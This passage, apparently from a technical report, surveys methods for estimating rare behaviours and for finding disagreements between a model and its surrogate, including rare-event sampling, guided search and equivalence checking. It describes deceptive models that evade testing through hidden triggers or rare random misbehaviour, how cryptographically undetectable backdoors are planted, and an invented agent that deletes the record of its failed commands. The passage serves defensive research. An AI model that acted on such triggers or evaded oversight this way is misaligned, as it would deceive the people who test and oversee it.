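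For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, RARETRAP ran three such rounds. In the final set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one response that long, too few for a useful estimate. Eshra and colleagues found that RARETRAP agreed with direct sampling in the four cases they compared, but they haven't validated its estimates for much rarer events.

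### The same model under different prompts

RARETRAP's prompts are strings of about 40 tokens that a formula selects using a small helper model. Changing the helper changes the prompts, which altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, the estimated chance that a response would reach 20,000 tokens was 54.5% with one helper and 0.93% with another. Both figures can be right because they describe different sets of prompts, just as the Pong tree's 99% and 60% agreement were both right. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

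A better estimator gives a more precise estimate of how often rare disagreements occur under one query distribution, but it can't show whether that is the right distribution.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as a change of source. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to a particular request, then had another model reword the request without trying to make it more effective at eliciting harm. In one case, the rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A disagreement rate measured on one phrasing may therefore differ greatly from the rate on another.

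### Rare answers to a single prompt

Angell and colleagues mainly study the randomness in a model's own answers. They gave several models 313 harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. A tester who compared only the most likely answers could therefore conclude that a surrogate that never gives harmful answers matches this model on nearly all the requests.

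Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling over answers. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy. The copy must be able to produce every answer the original can, for the same reason that the tester in the Welsh example needed to draw English prompts. Mixing the original's probabilities into the copy's ensures this. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

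The method requires access to the model's weights and depends on a second model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't recognise as harmful. In a test of agreement, the judge could also miss a difference between two answers.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a sample

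Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how a model will behave over many more prompts than they test. They measure the probability of an unwanted behaviour for each prompt in a small sample. This probability varies between prompts even if the behaviour never appears, and the highest probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the sample grows.

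Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, the negative logarithm of Q(n) approximately follows a power law:

−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k).

The method fits the constants c and k to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Suppose −ln Q is 8 for the top prompt in 100 and 4 for the top prompt in 1,000. It halves with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the forecast is 2 for the top prompt in 10,000 and 1 for the top prompt in 100,000. The corresponding probabilities are 0.03%, 1.8%, 13.5% and 36.8%. A behaviour that looked negligible in the small sample would probably appear in a large deployment.

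Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions, with an average error of 0.05 in the highest probability.

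They tested forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the sample, but a real deployment can be millions of times larger than the sample. They also assumed that the prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the sample. Even when that is true, a backdoor could make the forecast wrong. If a behaviour has a probability near zero without a certain phrase and near one with it, the jump can't be predicted from the ten worst prompts in a sample that lacks the phrase.

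### Applying the methods to disagreement

In principle, a tester can simply treat the model and the surrogate as one system that outputs a pair of answers, and define the rare event as the two answers differing. Wu and Hilton's definition covers this case.

Search and staged sampling also need a measure of how close an input is to causing a disagreement. When both systems choose their highest-scoring token, the tester can take the model's highest score for any token other than the surrogate's choice and subtract the model's score for that choice. The result is positive exactly when the model would choose a different token. RARETRAP's users can't see the token scores, so they would need a measure based on the text, such as how different the two answers are in meaning.

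Each method also relies on something that its developers checked only for the behaviour of one model:

| Study | What the method relies on | What to check before using it for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, search | Changes to the input gradually raise the target token's score | Does the disagreement score rise before the answers differ? |
| Parulekar and Liu | A distribution fitted to one model's activations | Does a joint distribution fit both systems, including at the extremes? |
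| Eshra and colleagues | A severity measure with many intermediate levels | Do partial differences lead towards the serious ones? |
| Angell and colleagues | An altered copy that shows the behaviour more often | Does the copy depart from the surrogate in all the ways the original does? |
| Jones and colleagues | The worst prompts follow one trend | Do disagreements with different causes follow one trend? |

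The tester can check the borrowed method on moderately rare disagreements, say one in 10,000, by measuring their frequency directly with a few million draws and seeing whether the method gets the same answer with far fewer. Success there wouldn't establish that the method works at one in a billion. A planted backdoor is also a useful check, because a narrow trigger is the hardest case for most of these methods. If half of a trigger phrase has no effect on either system, the disagreement score stays flat until the whole phrase is in place, so neither search nor staged sampling has a rising score to guide it.

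Single-model estimates can be used without substitution to find a minimum disagreement rate. As with the "SUDO" teacher and its student, two systems given the same inputs must disagree at a rate no lower than the difference between their rates of misbehaviour. If a model deletes files without asking in 8 tasks per million and its surrogate does so in 1, they disagree on at least 7 per million. This method doesn't give a maximum, and it covers only behaviour that the tester has thought to define.

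### Estimating without finding an example

Importance sampling and staged sampling of prompts both need to find an input that triggers the rare event. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly enough. The Center therefore wants to estimate probabilities from the network's structure, without needing such an input.

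Wu and Hilton give an example in which it is clearly possible to estimate an output's probability without finding an input that produces it. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that is easy to calculate from the input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is computationally infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

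Hilton applies the idea to deception. Suppose a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could show it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might recognise from inconsistencies that they are fake. The tester could instead randomise details such as the president's name, so that at least some of the possible articles would be convincing. An estimator could then analyse the model's internals and find, for instance, three units that each check one detail and trigger the bad behaviour when all three are active. If each unit is active on one input in 1,000 and they are independent, the probability of bad behaviour is one in a billion, which can be estimated even if nobody has seen all three active together.

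The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a plan to use such estimates in a form of adversarial training. One process searches for distributions of inputs on which the estimated rate of catastrophe is high, while another trains the model to lower that rate. The plan needs reliable ways to detect catastrophic outputs and to estimate how often they occur.

The best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes the distribution of inputs using statistics such as its averages, correlations and departures from a bell curve, then calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. In one test, on a network with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples.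 Its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. That many random samples would have had about a 1% chance of containing one such event.

They also used the method to train a student network to copy a random teacher without running either on sample inputs. Training the student required estimating the average gap between the two networks, which is closer to measuring disagreement than anything else in this line of research. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary distillation. The networks were only 16 and 8 units wide.

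Trained networks are much harder because training gives them structure that the estimator has to find. *AlgZoo* is the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) collection of tiny trained models. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters. Hilton acknowledges that an estimator may be unable to find a backdoor efficiently unless something points it out. In *returning to arc* (2026), ARC's returning executive director calls the wider research programme "an ambitious bet".

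### Whether good estimates are feasible

A former ARC researcher has published a more pessimistic assessment. Suppose someone gives a chatbot ten random words and wants to know the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with a particular threat. A huge number of unlikely stories could lead to that ending, and it is hard to see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the chatbot can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds.

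Correlations in the world cause a similar problem. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt has three unusual properties, each of which occurs in 2 prompts out of 10,000. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in 8 prompts per trillion. But if one in a hundred prompts with the first property also has the other two, the true rate is 2 per million, 250,000 times higher. A sample of 10,000 prompts probably wouldn't reveal the difference, and neither would the model's weights unless the model had learned the correlation.

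ARC's usual reply is that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model knows. A scheming model that waits for a signal presumably has some idea of how likely the signal is. The critic answers that it isn't clear what "knowing" means here, and that extracting a belief the model is hiding is a separate unsolved problem. The critic is more hopeful about training the model to lower a rough estimate, which may help even if the estimate is inaccurate.

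For deployed language models, the evidence so far favours the critic. Wu and colleagues showed that a calculation can beat sampling when a network has no learned structure, whereas a hidden trigger is learned structure. Their result is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate a trigger's probability in a trained model.

Even a perfect estimator would miss some triggers. A model could behave well until a prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but no tester can write a distribution of prompts that includes them with more than negligible probability. The estimated rate of misbehaviour would be practically zero, which would be correct for any distribution available today, but the model would still misbehave if someone factored the number and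 put the factors in a prompt.

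## Searching for states where the two disagree

A tester who only needs to find a disagreement, not estimate how common disagreements are, can search for the inputs on which the model and the surrogate differ most instead of drawing inputs at random. A single example disproves the claim that the two always agree, and examining it often reveals the cause.

### How a search works

A search can follow the disagreement score described earlier, which rises as the two systems get closer to disagreeing. In the Pong example, the tree wrongly keeps the paddle still when the ball is more than three units to the paddle's left. Suppose the network rates "left" 0.8 points below "stay" when the ball is one unit to the left, and 0.4 points below when it is two units to the left. A search guided by the score would keep moving the ball left and find the fault within a few steps, although such states make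 up only 1% of those in the network's own games.

Gradient search calculates how a slight change to each number in the input would affect the score, shifts the numbers in the direction that raises it, and repeats. This suits images and sensor readings. Words can't change slightly, so for text the search can only use the gradient to choose replacement tokens to try. A decision tree has no useful gradient, because its output stays the same until the input crosses a boundary, but the search can still follow the network's gradient.

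Evolutionary search needs only the systems' outputs. It scores a collection of inputs, keeps the best, and makes new ones by altering and combining them. In *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) evolve starting positions that reveal how a policy behaves in unusual situations. Their score rewards positions that lead to paths unlike those already found. A tester could add a reward for disagreement and keep the one for variety, so that the search would not return hundreds of versions of one fault.

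A tester can also train an adversary, a separate network that learns from past failures which inputs are likely to cause another.

### Two kinds of question

In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns an unknown rule using two kinds of query. A membership query returns the rule's classification of one input. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed copy of the whole rule is correct and, if it is not, returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the copy and the rule differ. The tests in earlier sections mostly use membership queries, because they check what the model does in one state at a time.

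Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L* to build surrogates for networks that read a string one character at a time and then accept or reject it. Each surrogate was a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that does the same job. The network can answer membership queries directly, but nobody can answer equivalence queries about it exactly, so the researchers approximated them as follows:

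1. Sort the network's internal states into a few groups, which gives a rough second copy of the network.
2. Run the rough copy alongside the proposed automaton until they disagree about a string.
3. Give that string to the network. If the network's answer differs from the automaton's, the string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the automaton.
4. Otherwise the groups are too coarse, so split one and continue.

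One network had learned to accept strings of letters and parentheses in which the parentheses were balanced. Each automaton that L* proposed was correct up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample extended that depth by one level. Within 400 seconds, the method found ten counterexamples and produced an automaton that was correct to depth eight. Testing random strings instead produced only two counterexamples and an automaton that was correct to depth two. A random six-character string drawn from 26 letters and two parentheses has about a one in 482 million chance of being "((()))".

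The search also uncovered faults in the networks themselves. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the search quickly found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

The method stops when the automaton matches the rough copy, but Weiss and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that the automaton matches the network. The method also works poorly when a network's behaviour is complicated. For the email network, it ran out of time with a 134-state automaton that did little better than guessing on the training strings.

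### Learning from weaker versions

If a system almost never fails, a search has few failures to guide it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this by using earlier versions of the same system, which failed more often. They tested agents that drove a simulated car, where failure meant hitting a wall, and agents that kept a simulated humanoid standing, where failure meant falling over.

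They trained a network on records from the agents' training to predict which starting conditions would lead to failure. To test a finished agent, they drew many starting conditions from the environment's usual distribution and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this until the agent failed.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
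| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Time for random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time for guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

*Medians for five agents per task.*

The humanoid agents trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more episodes than that to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

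The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. RARETRAP, the 2026 method described earlier, works without weaker versions of the agent but needs a score with many intermediate levels. Uesato and colleagues had only a record of success or failure.

A tester could apply the 2018 method to agreement by training the predictor on disagreements between the model and early versions of the surrogate. That should work for skills the surrogate learned gradually. It wouldn't help with a trigger that no version of the surrogate learned, because disagreements on triggered inputs would be just as rare with the early versions as with the final one.

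### Sorting what a search finds

The main objection to searching for disagreements is that it almost always finds some, because a surrogate is simpler than its model and is bound to differ from it somewhere. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) consider it typically impossible to prove that a network and its pruned version (a copy with some connections removed) always give the same answer across a large range of inputs, because pruning invariably changes behaviour. The number of disagreements found also depends on how long the search ran, so a raw count is a poor measure of a surrogate.

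The tester can deal with this by keeping only the disagreements that could occur in use and would matter if they did:

1. Run both systems on each input several more times. Drop the case if they differ no more often than two runs of the model do.
2. Check whether the input could occur. For a prompt, ask whether a user, a tool or an attacker could produce it. For a system that acts in sequence, look for a run that leads to the state from an ordinary start. Use runs of the model if the model will stay in service, and runs of the surrogate if it will take over.
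3. Let each system continue from that point, and drop the case if the difference has no practical effect.
4. Group the remaining cases by cause.

Suppose a company uses a surrogate to predict what its coding agent will do, and a search returns 200 disagreements. The figures are invented.

| Reason for removing cases | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| | | 200 |
| The difference disappears when both systems run again | 38 | 162 |
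| The input could not occur, such as a file with a negative size | 74 | 88 |
| The difference has no effect, such as another variable name | 61 | 27 |

In 19 of the 27 remaining cases, the model stops when a file is marked read-only, while the surrogate overwrites it. In another six, the surrogate misreads a date. In the last two, the model deletes the record of its own failed commands and the surrogate does not. The company now has three problems to investigate instead of 200. The last two cases are the most serious because they show the model misbehaving in a way the surrogate would not have predicted.

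The inputs came from a search for disagreements, so the 27 cases don't mean that the two systems disagree 13.5% of the time. The company has to estimate separately how often each problem occurs, for example by counting read-only files in its logs.

The second step can remove useful cases. Suppose that in one of the 74 impossible cases the model sends a password to an outside server. That input can't occur, but a realistic one might cause the same behaviour. An auditor should keep such a case and start a new search from it, gradually changing the input into a realistic one while checking that the behaviour persists.

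Uesato and colleagues chose only among conditions that the environment could generate, so they didn't have to sort out impossible cases afterward. But this search can't find any failure that depends on a condition the generator leaves out.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

The rule of three doesn't apply when a search finds nothing, because the rule requires random draws. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a difference if one existed, which a tester can measure by planting known differences. Suppose the search finds 18 of 20 branches removed from a tree, but none of ten planted trigger phrases. If it then finds nothing in the real surrogate, that is fairly good evidence that the surrogate has no missing branches of that kind, but no evidence about triggers.

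Developers also use searches to improve a system. In adversarial training, testers look for inputs that make the system misbehave, and the developer trains it until it behaves well on them. This may fix only the cases the testers found. Uesato and colleagues restarted each trained humanoid agent from all the positions in which it had fallen during training. One of the five agents no longer fell from any of them, although it still fell from others. Similarly, a surrogate retrained on its known disagreements with the model could still disagree with it in other states.

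The Alignment Research Center gives three reasons why adversarial training can fail with more capable systems. Users may try kinds of input the testers never considered. Attackers may search harder than the testers did. And an intelligent model may behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

The third reason leads to a harder problem, because a deceptive model might correctly predict that it will eventually receive a particular input that gives it a good opportunity to cause harm. If the testers don't know about that input, or can't create it, they can't find out what the model would do. The prime factors of RSA-2048, from the earlier example, could be such an input.

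A deceptive model might act harmfully at random, without a special input to trigger it. It could do this so rarely that a test would probably miss it, but often enough to cause harm in a large deployment.

The Alignment Research Center expects that even a model that is very good at recognising tests will occasionally mistake one for real use. Searching through many realistic scenarios therefore has some chance of catching the model, but the chance is small if such mistakes are very rare. The argument is hypothetical, and the Center gives no example of a model behaving this way.

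### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some backdoors, every efficient search will fail. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a model for deciding loan applications, and the company secretly wants to be able to get any application approved.

The company can do this with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The company builds the check into the model. If the last few digits of an application contain a valid signature for the rest of it, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it gives its normal answer. A customer who pays the company only has to change minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

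Suppose a tester has a copy of the model that is identical except that it lacks the backdoor, and can query both versions. To find any input on which they differ, the tester has to forge a signature. If each attempt has a one in 2^128 chance of success, a tester who had made a billion billion attempts per second since the Big Bang would have about a 0.1% chance of having succeeded. Seeing signed applications wouldn't help the tester create new ones. So even if a surrogate perfectly copies the model's normal behaviour, comparing the two can't rule out this kind of backdoor.

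The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester can only query the model. A tester who can read the model's weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who has the weights and training data, but only in simple networks whose early computations use random numbers.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extended this to deep networks whose first layer has fixed random weights and compresses the input, and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The trainer keeps a secret list of numbers that can be added to any input with almost no change in the output. Networks with and without the backdoor have nearly the same statistical distribution, so a tester who examined their weights with unlimited computing power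 could still barely tell them apart. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

Both results concern a trainer who deliberately builds in the backdoor. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker can't achieve the same protection only by labelling training examples. If 10,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model a secret trigger rule, a defender with 10,000 such examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. So a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attacker and defender both succeeded with a simple secret rule, and both did no better than chance with a cryptographically hard one.

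The defender still needs examples of the trigger, and the theorem doesn't help find the first one. It also doesn't cover a model that develops its own trigger, because no one has labelled examples of that trigger.

Detection is easier when the tester already has a suspicious input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this case using the game described earlier, in which the trigger is chosen at random. They showed that if functions of a given type can be learned efficiently from examples, backdoors in them can be detected efficiently too. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detection method exists for computer circuits in general. Decision trees are particularly easy when all inputs are equally likely, because the check takes no longer than running one tree. That rarely helps an auditor who suspects the network,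 because the tree is usually the surrogate.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function f, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). Instead of giving the model a suspicious input x, the user picks r at random, asks for the answers at x + r and r, and subtracts the second from the first. Neither input is likely to contain the trigger. But the user has to know that the correct answers follow such a pattern, and nobody knows this for most of what language models do.

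### Exact equivalence checking

Exact equivalence checking properly answers Angluin's second kind of question. It either proves that two systems agree on every input in some set or produces an input on which they differ. Tools for this already exist for computer chips. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for circuit designs written by language models, compares each design with a correct one. A program joins the two circuits so that they receive the same inputs, then uses a solver to check whether any input makes their outputs differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent. For circuits with memory, the proof covers only input sequences up to a set length.

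The same approach works for small neural networks. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, verification tools search a region of inputs for a counterexample to a property. If they prove that none exists, the property holds throughout the region. An engineer could check a surrogate tree the same way. VIPER's 31-node tree for Pong has 16 endpoints, each covering one region of states. For each region, the engineer would ask whether the network ever chooses a different action from the tree.

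The tool covers infinitely many inputs by calculating limits on the networks' outputs. Suppose the model outputs 2x and the surrogate 2.1x, where x is between 0 and 1, and the engineer wants to prove that they never differ by more than 0.2. If the tool treats the outputs separately, it finds that one is between 0 and 2 and the other between 0 and 2.1, so it cannot rule out a difference of 2.1. Splitting the range of x into 20 pieces and repeating the calculation on each is enough to prove the 0.2 limit. With five inputs that each needed 20 pieces, there would be 3.2 million combinations to check.

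Tracking the difference itself is much quicker. The difference is 0.1x, so it is never more than 0.1. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) used this idea to compare networks with compressed versions of themselves. The method works best when the two networks have the same structure and similar weights, as a pruned network and its original do. A tree or a small network trained from scratch has no matching weights to subtract.

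Even with this shortcut, equivalence checking remains hard in the worst case. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that it is still hard when the two networks' outputs only have to stay within a set distance of each other. The later work by Teuber and colleagues proved the same about checking whether two networks always choose the same answer. These properties differ because two networks can have close outputs but choose different answers, as when one scores two answers 0.51 and 0.49 and the other scores them 0.49 and 0.51.

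Their tool, VeryDiff, compares networks with pruned versions. On small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, it proved that the outputs stayed close in 150 cases and found counterexamples in 153. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, it proved closeness in 352 cases and found counterexamples in 62. For networks that classify particle collisions, VeryDiff proved a weaker property over larger regions: the two networks give the same answer whenever the original is confident enough. It proved this in 77 cases, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose tool. An auditor should be wary of relying on the weaker property, because it leaves out the inputs on which the original has low confidence.

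In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) applied exact checking to circuits of the kind described earlier, which keep only some parts of a network. They built circuits for four image-recognition tasks using two methods. One tested agreement with the network only on sample images, while the other also required a proof that the circuit's output stayed close to the network's for every small change to those images. They then checked how many of the sample-tested circuits met the stricter standard.

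| Images | Sample-tested circuits that met the standard | Average time to build a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runway views from a taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The sample-tested circuits took under a third of a second to build, but more than half of them failed in every task. The proven circuits all met the standard and were only slightly larger. For the digits, they averaged about 16 units, compared with 13 for the sample-tested circuits.

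Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models. Their proofs also cover only small changes to chosen images, so they would miss a trigger that looks very different from those images. To rule out an unknown trigger in a language model, an engineer would have to cover every prompt the model accepts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible prompts of just ten tokens.
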